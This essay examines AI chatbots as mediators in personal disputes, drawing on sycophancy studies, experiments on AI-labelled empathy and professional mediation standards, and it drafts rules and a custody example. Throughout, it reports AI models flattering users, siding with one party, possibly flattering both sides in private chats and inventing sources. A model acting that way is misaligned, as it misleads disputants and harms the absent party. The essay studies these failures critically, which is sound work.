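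Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training data caused the improvement, because Opus 4.7 differs from Opus 4.6 in many ways. Choosing conversations in which older models had failed may also make a newer one look better by comparison. And since Claude did the grading, it would miss any problem that both it and the tested model fail to recognize. Still, the result suggests that developers can reduce this kind of sycophancy without making a model refuse to discuss relationships.

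### How often models side with the user

Anthropic's figures have no human comparison. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with people who had answered the same requests for advice. On 3,027 general questions, the human advisers endorsed what the person had done 39% of the time, and the models' rate was on average 47% higher. The calculation excludes responses that took no explicit position, which were most of a typical model's responses, but Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted in other ways. The human advisers were newspaper-style columnists and popular Reddit commenters, who may be blunter than a friend would be.

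A second test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every post, the community had decided that they were. The models disagreed with the community in 51% of cases on average, but a model that answered at random would disagree half the time. The test cannot separate leniency from poor judgement because it included no posts in which the community had sided with the writer. The first comparison is better evidence that models lean towards the user.

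### Effects on willingness to repair

Cheng and colleagues then ran two randomised experiments on how this affects people. In one, participants imagined being a Reddit poster whom the community had blamed, and read an AI response that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the other, participants discussed a real conflict from their own past with a version of GPT-4o. The table shows the estimated effect of the sycophantic version compared with the critical one, in points on a seven-point scale.

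| | Imagined conflict | Own past conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 800 |
| Contact with the AI | One written response | Eight rounds of live chat |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Likelihood of using the model again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

The measure of willingness to repair combines three statements: that one should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about oneself. After a single live chat, willingness to repair was about 10% lower with the sycophantic model.

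The size of this effect is hard to interpret because the comparison model was instructed to treat the participant's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" rather than to stay neutral. The half-point difference is therefore between people who were flattered and people who were condemned. It might exist mostly because flattery made people stubborn or mostly because criticism made them contrite. A third group talking to a model that took no position would help separate these explanations, and its results would be the most interesting to anyone designing a mediator.

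Less willingness to apologise is also not always a bad result, since some participants may have owed no apology. Nobody had judged who was at fault in their conflicts. The experiment recorded what participants said they would do and did not check whether they did it.

The sycophantic model mentioned the other person less often and was less likely to consider their point of view, which may be how it reduced participants' willingness to repair the relationship. Participants described it as "objective" or "fair" about as often as they did the critical model. Developers of AI mediators therefore can't rely on users to notice when a mediator has sided with them.

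### Validating a feeling without endorsing a story

In active listening, a helper names what a person feels, which can easily turn into agreeing with the person's account of what happened. Anger usually includes a belief that someone has done wrong. "Your anger makes sense" can mean that anyone with that belief would be angry, or that the belief is true. An angry person will probably hear the second meaning even if the helper meant the first.

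Suppose Marta, on her own, tells a chatbot that her former flatmate Joel ruined the carpet, ignored her for three weeks and was obviously hoping she would pay for everything. The chatbot could endorse her story:

"You have every right to be furious. Joel ruined the carpet and then hid so that you'd be left with the bill. You deserve better than that."

Or it could respond to the feeling and leave the facts open:

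"You sound furious, and being left waiting for an answer about money would upset a lot of people. I've only heard your side, so I can't tell how the carpet got damaged or why he went quiet. What has he said about it?"

In both messages, the chatbot acknowledges that Marta is angry. In the first, it also accepts her account of the damage, guesses at Joel's motive and judges him. That message would probably please her more, but it would make the next one harder to get right, since a model that keeps its messages consistent will tend to build on the claim that Joel hid.

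In the experiment with imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues also varied the style of the responses, from machine-like to that of a close friend. The verdict greatly changed how far people thought they were in the right, but the friendly style did not. A mediator can therefore be warm, including in the second message, as long as it keeps its warmth separate from any finding about who did what.

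Leaving the facts open has a drawback when someone describes danger. If Marta wrote that Joel had blocked the door to stop her leaving, a chatbot's remark that it had heard only one side could sound like disbelief. The chatbot can take the possible danger seriously and ask whether she is safe now without first judging Joel's character.

### Separating couples

Professionals have worried most openly about one-sided advice in divorce. In a November 2026 statement listed on its *FMC News Releases* page, the Family Mediation Council, which sets standards for family mediators in England and Wales, urged separating couples not to rely on AI chatbots for life-changing decisions. In February, the Council's *Guidance on the use of AI in Family Mediation* (2026) had given mediators general principles for using AI in their own work, after they raised many questions and concerns. The November warning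 is professional advice and not in itself evidence that chatbots have made separations worse. Mediators also have an interest in couples choosing mediation.

The studies of Claude and the experiments by Cheng and colleagues give the warning some indirect support, although none of them followed couples through a separation. Evidence from family law is weaker. In Solicitors Journal's *AI impacts legal disputes during divorce*, family lawyers report that clients arrive with skewed expectations after asking a chatbot what they are entitled to, and that this prolongs negotiations and raises costs. The lawyers offer no figures, and they would not see couples who asked ChatGPT and then settled amicably without a lawyer. Hilborne (2026), in *Family law AI tools “could make conflict worse”*, covers a report with a similar concern, that litigants' use of AI could undermine professionals' efforts to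 de-escalate family conflict.

The lawyers describe a somewhat different problem from sycophancy. A chatbot that doesn't flatter someone can still give them false hopes by getting the law wrong or by applying a general rule to an unusual case, so making it less agreeable would not fix the problem.

### When the system hears both sides

In a shared conversation, Joel can answer Marta's account himself, and he would see if the mediator sided with her. Anthropic suspects that hearing only one side is part of what makes Claude sycophantic. If so, a second account should reduce the sycophancy, but none of these studies tested this. Researchers could run a simple test by giving a model the same dispute first with one account and then with both, and counting how often it blames someone in each case.

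When an AI mediator talks privately with each disputant, it again hears one side at a time and may flatter both. Bergen and Kraus's preparatory interviews already suggested this risk. Approval ratings would not reveal the flattery, since both disputants might be very happy with the mediator until they learned what it had told the other.

One disputant may also object more often than the other. Marta might send six complaints about a proposed split while Joel sends one. If models tend to give way under pressure, a mediator may come to favour Marta, even when it has both accounts. This is a guess based on conversations with a single user, but the possibility is serious enough to test.

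Some couples already use a chatbot together. Faisal's article mentions a couple in their forties who turn to ChatGPT when an argument gets heated because it slows the conversation down. Michigan Public's reporter tried it as a mediator during a quarrel with a new boyfriend. Neither case shows how well ChatGPT mediates. If one partner does all the typing, the system may still get mostly one side of the dispute.

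Disputants may also consult a chatbot before they meet the mediator. Marta could arrive more certain that she is right, with a description of Joel's character and an opening message that both came from the chatbot. The evidence doesn't show how long such effects last or whether they make a dispute harder to settle. But her first message may not reflect what she wants, so the mediator should ask her.

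## Human techniques that may not work for a machine

To judge whether a technique will transfer to an AI mediator, we need to know why it works between people. Asking Marta what she wants works mainly through her answer, so it may not matter much who asks. Other techniques depend on the person using them. A police negotiator who admits to being frightened, or who stays on a cold bridge until dawn, offers something a language model may not have.

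### Empathy under an AI label

Researchers have studied this most closely for empathy, by separating who wrote a reply from who the reader thinks wrote it. In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak asked people to describe a difficult situation they had faced. Each person then received a reply from either Bing Chat or another participant, labelled, truly or falsely, as written by an AI or a human. The figures below come from *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a course page that reanalyses the study's public data on 455 people.

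| Rating on a seven-point scale | Effect of AI authorship | Effect of an AI label | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reply was accurate about what I said | +0.69 | −0.32 | +0.37 |
| The responder understood me | +0.72 | −0.70 | +0.02 |
| I felt heard | +0.57 | −0.68 | −0.11 |
| I felt connected to the responder | +0.64 | −0.93 | −0.29 |

The effects of authorship and label were independent, so their sum estimates how an honestly labeled AI reply compares with an honestly labeled human reply. For feeling heard, Wakslak said in a USC news release (2024), the two effects "essentially cancel each other out". Each sum could be off by about 0.4 points, so the last column is only a rough guide. The evidence is clearer that the label reduced connection much more than accuracy. An AI mediator that discloses what it is can therefore probably convince Marta that it has followed her story, but making her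 feel close to it may be harder.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people, in which AI wrote all the replies but some were labelled as human-written. People found the replies more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had written them. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, the label mattered when a reply claimed to share the person's feelings or to care about them, but made almost no difference when the reply concentrated on understanding the person.

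Newer work suggests the penalty is not universal. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026), people rated relationship advice written for a stranger. In the first experiment, with 641 people, the authorship label had no significant effect. In the second, with 500 people, which repeated the label on every page, an AI label lowered ratings of overall quality (from 3.91 to 3.60 out of 5) and of how far the author seemed to share the reader's feelings (from 3.41 to 3.08). It did not significantly affect ratings of how well the author seemed to recognise those feelings. In both experiments, people preferred the AI-written advice whatever the label. Someone in the middle of their own quarrel may react differently.

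Adding a human does not necessarily remove the penalty. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated the same text as less empathic when they thought a doctor had written it with AI help, and the drop was about as large as when they thought AI had written it alone. Rubin and colleagues also found that replies presented as human seemed less empathic when people suspected AI help. A human mediator who lets a model draft sympathetic messages may therefore seem less empathic if the parties suspect it.

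In all these experiments, people read replies to one person's problem, with no opponent involved. Hale and Gratch did test an AI mediator in a dispute, but they told participants only afterwards which of the others were AI, so their results don't show how an angry seller responds to a mediator they know is a machine.

### Saying "I'm frightened"

Self-disclosure works between people partly because the listener learns something about the speaker. In the early-request script from the simulated bridge incident, the negotiator says "I get really frightened". This gives the person on the bridge evidence that someone is worried about them, but only if they believe it.

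Nobody has established whether language models have feelings. A model can produce a statement of fear whether or not it feels any, so the statement is not evidence of fear, and the developer can't vouch for it. "I care about you both" has the same problem. Most people seem to share these doubts. In the interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all participants regarded AI empathy as a programmed simulation, and most thought it did not involve resonating with someone or caring about them.

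Rubin and colleagues compared AI and human labels, not replies with and without claims of feeling, so their results don't show whether such claims also backfire. A reply that includes "I care" may do worse under an AI label than under a human one and still do better than an AI reply without it. Until someone tests this directly, the case against such claims rests on honesty.

An AI mediator can usually keep the useful part of the message without claiming to have feelings. Instead of telling Marta that her insult is upsetting, it can tell her that Joel may stop reading if he gets it. It can also cite other people's experience, an approach that *Chat agents respond more empathetically by using hearsay experience* explores. If it has a real source, the mediator might tell Marta that many tenants find a silent flatmate harder to bear than the bill. But a model could easily invent those tenants,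 which would be no more honest than inventing a feeling.

### Promises

In the stairway model, trust means that the person sees the negotiator as honest, sincere and, in the words of CREST's article, "capable of delivering on promises". The slower script in the bridge experiment included a promise of support that was meant to build this trust.

A person who makes a promise will normally remember it, can act on it, and loses something by breaking it. If Joel owes Marta money and an AI mediator promises to "make sure this gets sorted", the mediator may keep no memory of the promise after the conversation ends, can't visit Joel to collect the money, and has no reputation among Marta's friends to lose. Marta therefore has no good reason to rely on the promise.

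Software can reliably enforce some narrower promises. If the operator has built the two private chats so that nothing passes between them without permission, "Joel won't see this unless you approve it" may be safer than the same promise from a tired human with two sets of notes. A model that was only told to keep secrets could still reveal one. Even with that separation, Marta is trusting the operator, who wrote the access rules and decides how long to store her messages.

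An AI mediator's warmth may also mislead people about privacy. Some people in the privacy interviews expected stronger privacy and security protection from a chatbot that seemed empathic. A disputant who feels understood could therefore assume the chat is confidential, so the mediator should explain who can read it before asking anything personal.

### Presence and time

People often want a reply from a human even when they rate a machine's replies more highly. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let participants choose the source of each reply and always labelled it truthfully. Participants chose a human 57% to 62% of the time in the first three studies, but in the second they rated the AI replies 0.83 points higher for empathy on a seven-point scale. The gap shrank to 0.18 in the third study, which used human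 replies that earlier researchers had selected for quality, so people may rate a skilled human mediator's replies almost as highly as an AI's.

One explanation for the preference, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, is that people value human empathy because it takes time and effort. Wenger and colleagues' participants, however, thought that more effort had gone into the AI replies, which complicates this explanation. People may also want more than effort from a human. In Rubin and colleagues' research, some participants chose to wait for a person who would read their story but not reply.

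A negotiator who stays for many hours at a siege shows commitment and gives the other person time to calm down. An AI mediator that writes "I have all night" shows no commitment, because it gives up nothing by waiting. But a two-hour break still gives the person two hours to calm down, so any benefit that comes from time alone should be the same with an AI mediator.

An AI mediator also has time for work that people skip. Bergen and Kraus cite a survey of over 1,000 mediators in which 34% skipped substantive conversations before the session in civil cases and 61% did so in family cases. An AI mediator could hold such a conversation with both sides on the same evening.

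### Authority

A police officer's politeness may count for more because the officer could have given an order or made an arrest instead. A court mediator can't impose terms, but has professional training, the court's backing and a judge nearby. An AI mediator has only the standing that its operator or the disputants give it.

Disclosing the use of AI may reduce that standing. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted individuals and organisations less after learning that they had used AI, because using it seemed less legitimate. These experiments did not involve mediators, but a court that replaced its mediators with a model could face a similar reaction.

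People can also treat a machine's answer as authoritative. *AI Mediation*, from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, describes a lease dispute in which the landlord wanted $550,000 and the lease's guarantor would pay no more than $120,000. The mediator, Myer Sankary, asked ChatGPT for a figure and kept it secret. Both sides agreed to accept it if they couldn't settle. They then resumed bargaining and settled at $270,000, only $5,000 less than ChatGPT's figure. According to the Program, neither side wanted to leave the decision to ChatGPT. A sealed figure from a retired judge might have worked just as well, and the parties had moved the process close to arbitration by agreeing to be bound by a number they hadn't seen.

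Lower trust does not reliably mean less influence. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a flattering chatbot. A banner stating that it was an AI had no detectable effect, perhaps because people already knew. A banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong lowered their trust, but did not reliably change how right they thought they were or how willing they were to repair the relationship. An AI mediator could therefore lack the standing to get someone to stop shouting, yet still convince them that they owe the other person nothing.

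### Tone, silence and the watching opponent

Several listening skills depend on sound. "You sound hurt" can be a question or a judgment, depending on the tone of voice. A negotiator can stay silent to encourage the other person to go on, but silence in a chat may mean that the system has crashed. A written "uh-huh" arrives as a separate message and can interrupt the person it is meant to encourage. An AI mediator can replace some of these signals with words, for example by telling someone to take their time and that it won't write again until they reply.

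Text also encourages longer messages. Hale and Gratch coded what each message did and found that the average AI message did about three things, such as suggesting an action, asking for clarification and proposing a trade, while the average human message did about one. A disputant may answer the easiest part of such a message and ignore the rest.

These problems come from the medium, and voice systems could solve some of them. But a warmer voice would not solve the problem that the other disputant is also listening. If Joel watches the mediator become friendly with Marta, he may conclude that he is outnumbered.

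Private chats avoid this, unless Marta and Joel later compare what the mediator told each of them. *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* recommends giving people control over how their private reflections become public. That would protect what Marta said, but she might still think less of the mediator after reading what it said to Joel.

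### One model in thousands of disputes

Human mediators have habits too, but different mediators have different ones. Suppose each mediator in a deposit scheme leans towards tenants or landlords by an amount that varies around zero with a standard deviation of σ. If m mediators share the cases equally, the scheme's average lean has a standard deviation of:

σ / √m

If mediators independently lean towards one side or the other by typically 20 pounds per dispute, the average lean across 50 mediators is typically about 3 pounds. If one model handles every case, nothing cancels out. A model that leaned 20 pounds towards landlords would move 200,000 pounds from tenants to landlords over 10,000 disputes, although nobody reading a single case would notice. The same applies to habits of style, including ones that suit some cultures better than others.

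A developer can measure one model's lean across thousands of cases and correct it everywhere at once, as Bergen and Kraus did on a small scale when they rewrote their instructions to reduce flattery. Retraining 50 human mediators would take much longer. But an undetected fault does more harm in a widely used model, because it affects many more disputes.

Disputants can learn a model's habits as well. A tenant may use the mediator once, while a letting agency uses it every week and can learn which phrases lead to better proposals. Lawyers already learn the preferences of local mediators, but they can't rehearse against a copy of one. If the mediator runs on a publicly available model, the agency can try 30 versions of its opening statement overnight and submit the one that works best. None of the experiments with AI mediators has tested this, since their participants couldn't practise this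 way.

### When having no feelings helps

A machine's lack of feelings can be an advantage. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports six studies on support after minor slights and rude encounters. In one, 1,099 people imagined such an encounter and heard the same recorded message of support. They worried less about being judged when they thought the message came from an AI (2.80 on a five-point scale) than from a hotline worker (3.12) or a colleague (3.21). In live text exchanges with 448 people about real encounters, the average worry ratings were 1.39 for an AI and 1.74 for a human.

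This might make it easier for Marta to admit privately that she had left a wet plant pot on the carpet. But people in the live exchange had very little fear of judgement from either the AI or a human, and those who wrote to the AI expressed no more distress. Marta may also be more afraid of Joel's judgement, and that fear would return as soon as she thought he might find out.

### Training for problems a machine may not have

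Much human training tries to change the helper's own state. The Tempe and Chicago police courses, for example, taught officers to notice their own feelings or stress. A language model has no physical stress response and does not get tired. The psychologist Desmond Ong told the Association for Psychological Science that an AI is "always available, it's never tired, it's always patient." If a course reduced the use of force by helping officers manage stress, its lessons may do nothing for a model that doesn't have that stress.

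This is a reason to expect less benefit from such training, but it doesn't guarantee calm messages. Models learn from human writing, where people often answer insults with sarcasm, so a model might reply sarcastically after 40 insults without being angry. It also doesn't make a model impartial. The Program on Negotiation quotes a mediation company's claim that AI systems are free of emotions and personal biases. Hale and Gratch point out that models learn from text containing many of the same biases as people, and a model can pick up those biases without having any emotions.

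The Chicago course also taught officers to distrust first impressions and consider other explanations. A model that hears Marta's story and concludes that Joel hid from her seems to make the mistake of trusting a first impression. Officers probably make this mistake partly because of stress and the need to decide within seconds. A model may make it because training has taught it to agree with the user, or because, as the psychologist Mark Thornton told the Association for Psychological Science, it "only has the information you feed it."

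The Chicago remedy might still work for a different reason. Before replying, the model could list three explanations for Joel's silence, such as shame, illness or a lost phone, and ask a question that would help tell them apart. This would counter a one-sided story even if stress had nothing to do with the error. But Lee and colleagues tested models on when to intervene and found that extra reasoning doesn't always help. A model could also list the explanations and then write the message it would have written anyway.

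Researchers could test whether first accounts carry too much weight by giving a model both sides of the same dispute, once with Marta's account first and once with Joel's, and asking each time what share of the blame is Joel's. If the answers are b₁ and b₂, the average of b₁ − b₂ over many disputes measures the advantage of speaking first, and should be close to zero. Repeating the test with the list of explanations would show whether the Chicago remedy reduces this advantage.

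### Which techniques are likely to transfer

The ratings below are judgements, because no study has compared how well these techniques work for human mediators and for openly labelled AI mediators in real disputes.

| Technique | Transfer | Reason | Missing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions, and asking for the disputants' own solutions | Likely | The value lies mostly in the answer | Assign real disputes at random to an AI mediator that asks or one that proposes |
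| Paraphrase and summary | Likely | The speaker can check them, and an AI label does little harm to perceived accuracy | Have both disputants rate summaries by openly labelled human and AI mediators |
| Breaks and a slower exchange | Likely | Time passes whoever suggests it | Vary the delay between angry messages at random |
| Emotional labelling | Doubtful | It shows understanding, but the other side may hear agreement | Send the same label privately and in front of the opponent |
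| Rapport | Doubtful | An AI label reduces connection, and there are two people to win over | Measure both disputants' trust before and after they see each other's chats |
| Promises | Doubtful | Software can keep only narrow ones | Count how often the system keeps its word when a disputant tries to make it break it |
| Pauses | Doubtful | Silence in text is ambiguous | Compare silence with a message telling the person to take their time |
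| Considering other explanations | Doubtful | The error looks similar but may have a different cause | Swap the order of the accounts, with and without the list |
| Disclosing fear or concern | Unlikely | Nobody can vouch for the feeling | Compare an honest statement of consequences with no such statement |
| Patience as a sign of commitment | Unlikely | Waiting costs the system nothing | Compare offers of unlimited time from labelled human and AI mediators |
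| Restraint backed by power | Unlikely | The system has no power to hold back | Compare the same AI mediator with and without a court's endorsement |
| Managing one's own stress and anger | Unlikely | The human problem is probably absent | Check whether messages get worse over a long, abusive conversation |

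## Behaviours an AI mediator's specification should contain

A specification has to turn this evidence into instructions and show how binding each one is. The *Model Standards for Family and Divorce Mediation* (2025), from the Association of Family and Conciliation Courts (AFCC), use three words to do this. "Shall" leaves the mediator no discretion, "should" allows a departure only for a very strong reason, and "may" leaves the choice to the mediator's judgement. The rules below use "must" instead of "shall".

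How binding a rule is does not depend on how much evidence supports it. A mediator must keep a promise of secrecy even if no trial has shown that secrecy helps people settle. The grades in the table therefore describe only the evidence:

- Trial: a controlled experiment with people tested the behaviour or something close to it.
- Observation: researchers studied real sessions or conversations, where other causes could explain the result.
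- Plausible but untested: the case rests on argument, simulations or professional practice.
- Contested: the evidence points both ways.

| Rule for the mediator | Evidence | Grade | What a tester looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| You must tell both people at the start that you are an AI, who can read each chat, and that they may refuse any proposal or leave. | An AI label costs some felt connection, but honesty requires it | Plausible but untested | Whether the notice comes before the first personal question, and whether the mediator still admits to being an AI when someone upset asks |
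| Until both have given their account, you must attribute each claim to the person who made it, and must not describe anyone's motives or character. | People were less willing to repair a relationship after a chatbot took their side than after one blamed them | Trial, with one user at a time | Whether the descriptions change when the other account comes first |
| You should name a feeling as a guess and leave disputed facts open. | Parents felt more heard when court mediators did this, but reached fewer agreements | Observation | Whether someone reading as the other disputant thinks the message takes sides |
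| Before passing on an insult, you should offer the writer a short rewording that keeps the complaint, and let the writer choose. | People rated chats with their partners higher when they got such suggestions | Trial, small | Whether every claim in the original survives |
| You should ask both people for their own solutions before you offer any. | In court studies this went with more settlement and less sense of pressure | Observation | The order of questions and proposals, and whether both people got the question |
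| If both are stuck, or both ask, you may set out two or more possible trades. You must say that either person can refuse them all. | Optional proposals raised satisfaction in an experiment on sales, but recommending terms had mixed results in court studies | Contested | Whether the mediator presses a proposal after a refusal |
| You may challenge a position in private, using something the person has said. | Recordings of suicide negotiations include challenges that worked, but not a failure rate | Observation, in crisis talks only | Whether the mediator challenges both sides about equally hard |
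| You should stay silent while the two are answering each other's points without insults or threats. | Models tend to step in sooner than people would, and the most talkative simulated mediators did worst | Plausible but untested | How often the mediator writes in disputes that are going well |
| You may talk to each person separately, but must not reveal anything from a private chat, even by a hint, without that person's consent. | Separate meetings had mixed results in court studies, and secrecy is a professional duty | Contested, for the meetings | Whether the other side can work out a planted secret |
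| You must ask each person privately about specific signs of abuse before joint talks, and keep watching. If a sign appears, you must pause and check on safety in private. | Mediators using their usual screening missed about half of the violence that a detailed questionnaire found | Observation | Whether the mediator notices hints of different strengths, and what the other person learns |
| You must stop if either person asks, or cannot take part safely and freely, and offer a human who can take over. | Professional standards require stopping, but nobody seems to have compared early and late stopping | Plausible but untested | Whether the mediator tries to persuade someone who has asked to stop |

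None of the grades comes from a trial of AI mediators in real disputes. In the Virginia Beach police trial, officers communicated better but used no less force, so a mediator could also pass every check in the last column without helping the people in the dispute.

### What counts as revealing a secret

The American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution adopted the *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005) for all kinds of mediation. The standards forbid mediators to convey anything from a private session "directly or indirectly" without consent. A system that also proposes terms can convey private information indirectly. If Marta has privately named 200 pounds as her limit and the mediator then suggests 200 pounds, it has given Joel her limit without quoting her.

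A strict reading would also forbid the design that Yang and Nyarko tested, in which a model drew on confidential interviews to propose a better deal, because each side can learn something about the other from any good proposal of that kind. To deal with this, the mediator could ask for consent beforehand, explaining that it will use people's priorities to shape proposals but never the least they would accept. A tester can run the same dispute with Marta's limit at 200 pounds and then at 280, and check that the proposals stay the same.

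Some secrets are unsafe to keep. AFCC requires mediators to explain the limits of confidentiality, and recommends giving examples such as child maltreatment and threats of suicide or violence. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* calls for extra care with requests from users under 18 to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour. An AI mediator between a teenager and a parent would need similar care, since "Don't tell Mum" could be about a broken phone or a dangerous adult.

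### An argument over Christmas

Leila and Mark are separated and share the care of their eight-year-old son, Sam. They are arguing by text about the two-week Christmas holiday. Their AI mediator sees each message before delivering it and also has a private chat with each parent. It has told them what it is and has asked each of them privately about specific signs of abuse. Neither reported any.

Mark writes, "You're a selfish liar. You changed the dates last year and I lost Christmas Eve with him. I'm having him from the 20th." The insult triggers the rule on rewording. The mediator tells Mark privately that it can send the message as it is, but that Leila may find it easier to reply about the dates without the first sentence. Mark removes that sentence but keeps his complaint about last year and his demand.

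Leila replies that they agreed in September that she would have Sam until Boxing Day, and Mark says they agreed nothing of the kind. Now the rule against characterising either side applies. The mediator shouldn't endorse Leila's version, but it also shouldn't call this a misunderstanding, because that would be a finding that neither of them is lying. It could write to both:

"You remember September differently. If either of you has a message about it, you can share it here. If not, you could settle this year's dates without deciding who is right. What plan would work for each of you?"

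If Leila finds a text in which Mark wrote "OK, until Boxing Day", the mediator can point to it and still be neutral, because both of them can read it.

Leila suggests a handover at noon on the 26th. Mark explains why Christmas Eve matters to him, and they discuss it for several messages while the mediator stays silent. Then Leila writes, "Fine. Have him for the whole fortnight. I just don't want you turning up here again."

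Leila's sudden and complete concession, together with the remark about Mark's visits, may be a sign of fear. A model trained to find agreement would see one here, because she has offered more than Mark asked for, but the mediator shouldn't record the terms. It also mustn't ask her in the shared chat what she means, because Mark would see the question and her answer. It tells both parents that it is pausing the discussion of dates and will write to each of them separately. In the private chat, it asks Leila whether anyone else can read her phone and whether she is safe, and then what happened the last time Mark came round.

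If she answers that Mark annoyed her by arriving early and staying too long, the mediator can ask whether she really wants to give up the fortnight, and carry on if she wishes. If she answers that he banged on the door for an hour at night, the mediator should end the negotiation, tell her how to reach a domestic-abuse service and the emergency services, and offer to pass the case to a trained person. If she doesn't answer, the mediator must not treat her silence as consent to the terms.

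AFCC requires mediators to watch for abuse throughout, even if they found no sign of it at the first screening, and recommends ending a mediation in a way that reduces the risk of harm afterwards. The mediator should therefore tell Mark only that the talks have stopped. Even a pause could give Leila away if the mediator never paused for any other reason. Checking privately with both parents before every agreement would make a pause less revealing, though it would slow down disputes in which nobody is afraid.

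### Fixed rules or judgement

Anthropic used to give Claude a list of separate principles and now gives it a long document that explains the reasons behind them. *Claude's new constitution* argues that a model needs to understand why it should behave in certain ways to use good judgement in new situations, because rigid rules can work badly in cases nobody foresaw. Anthropic accepts that fixed rules make behaviour more predictable and easier to test, and it still sets a few "hard constraints" where the stakes are very high.

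OpenAI puts more weight on written rules. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) points out that a model rarely knows a user's full situation, and that even a more intelligent model would face choices between values that have no agreed right answer. Public rules also let people tell whether a behaviour is intended or a mistake.

In practice the two approaches overlap. OpenAI combines hard rules with defaults that users can change, and doesn't expect explicit rules to cover everything that matters. Anthropic's constitution contains mostly broad principles. But it also ranks priorities and separates strong duties from weak ones, as Shany notes in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*.

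Fixed rules have a further advantage in mediation because two people are comparing how the mediator treats them. If Mark objects to a pause, the mediator can point to a rule that would have applied to Leila as well. A model that relies on its own judgement may also give way to whoever argues longest. But a simple rule, such as a list of alarming words, would have failed in the Christmas dispute. It would have flagged "I'm afraid Tuesday is no good" and missed "Have him for the whole fortnight".

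Fixed rules are best suited to prohibiting actions that do lasting damage and are easy to check, such as revealing a secret, claiming to be human or carrying on after someone asks to stop. Deciding whether two people are stuck is better left to the mediator's judgement.

For signs of fear, a specification can fix how cautious the mediator should be instead of listing words. Let p be the probability that the person is in danger, H the harm of carrying on if they are, and C the cost of a needless pause. Pausing is the better choice when:

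p × H > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (C + H)

If continuing in a dangerous case is 50 times as bad as pausing needlessly, the mediator should pause whenever the probability of danger is above 1/51, or about 2%. Ending the mediation needlessly is worse than pausing needlessly, so it should require stronger signs of danger. The figure of 50 is a value judgement, which the operator should make openly. Any estimate of the probability from a text message will also be rough. Still, the calculation shows why a mediator should pause on fairly weak evidence.

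### Asking or proposing

Some disputants are stuck and would welcome a proposal, and a model may be good at making one. Wolters Kluwer's *AI can now resolve commercial disputes. Is the world ready?* describes an informal test on twelve past disputes. Prompts led a model through the possible outcomes of a trial, the probability of each and the expected value, then asked for a settlement figure. All twelve figures were within 10% of the sum the parties had agreed.

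That result is impressive, but the test is weak evidence for letting a mediator propose terms. The writer runs an experimental AI settlement service and reports results obtained after refining the prompts, perhaps on the same twelve cases. Matching a past settlement also doesn't show that the settlement was fair. The writer doubts that disputants would trust such a figure, because part of the value of a long negotiation is that it convinces people the last offer is the best they will get. An expected value would also be little help to Leila and Mark, whose dispute is about how to divide Christmas.

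Parties can give more weight to a proposal from a mediator than to one from an opponent, and a widely used model could bias thousands of disputes in the same direction. AFCC requires mediators to encourage the parties to generate options. It doesn't ban mediators from making proposals, but they must tell the parties that they can refuse any proposal and must never pressure them to settle.

These considerations support asking first and proposing later, as in the table, unless both people ask for a figure straight away. Under the 2005 Model Standards, the parties' right to decide for themselves covers the design of the process as well as the outcome.

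### Neutrality or protecting the weaker party

A mediator that tries to help the weaker party must first decide which party is weaker, often from a few text messages. It could mistake a short reply for a sign of fear, or good spelling for a sign of power. The other party may also feel outnumbered and leave.

Treating unequal people identically can disadvantage the weaker one. If Mark's solicitor drafts his messages while Leila types hers on the bus, it is unfair to give each of them ten minutes to accept an offer.

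Professional standards differ in how much they require of a mediator here. The 2005 Model Standards state that a mediator cannot personally ensure that each party chooses freely, and recommend telling people, where appropriate, that other professionals can help them decide. AFCC's 2025 standards for family cases go further, requiring mediators to address anything that might keep a party from participating meaningfully, including abuse, poor literacy and financial pressure. If only one party has a lawyer present, the mediator should consider the imbalance and may pause or end the session. AFCC still requires impartiality, but defines it to include a commitment to helping all participants.

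An AI mediator can protect both parents' ability to take part without supporting either claim. Before any agreement, it could privately ask each parent to explain the terms in their own words, and give both the same time to get advice. It should give legal information to both or to neither. Leila may benefit more from these steps than Mark, but he can see that they apply to him too.

This doesn't remove the conflict completely. AFCC's possible reasons to stop include an agreement that the mediator reasonably believes to be "unconscionable or unsafe", and a mediator can't call terms unconscionable without judging their merits. An AI mediator that suspects an agreement is unconscionable or unsafe should pause and refer the decision to a person where it can.

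### Whether calming people silences a grievance

Anger is sometimes justified, and a mediator that calms people may help hide a real wrong. A tenant whose landlord has left her without heating for a month has good reason to be furious. Her anger shows how serious the problem is and may be the only pressure she can apply. The landlord, who isn't living in the cold, can easily stay polite. A mediator that responds mainly to hostile language will keep correcting the tenant and may treat her tone as the problem. If it settles 500 such complaints in private chats, perhaps nobody will notice that they all concern the same landlord.

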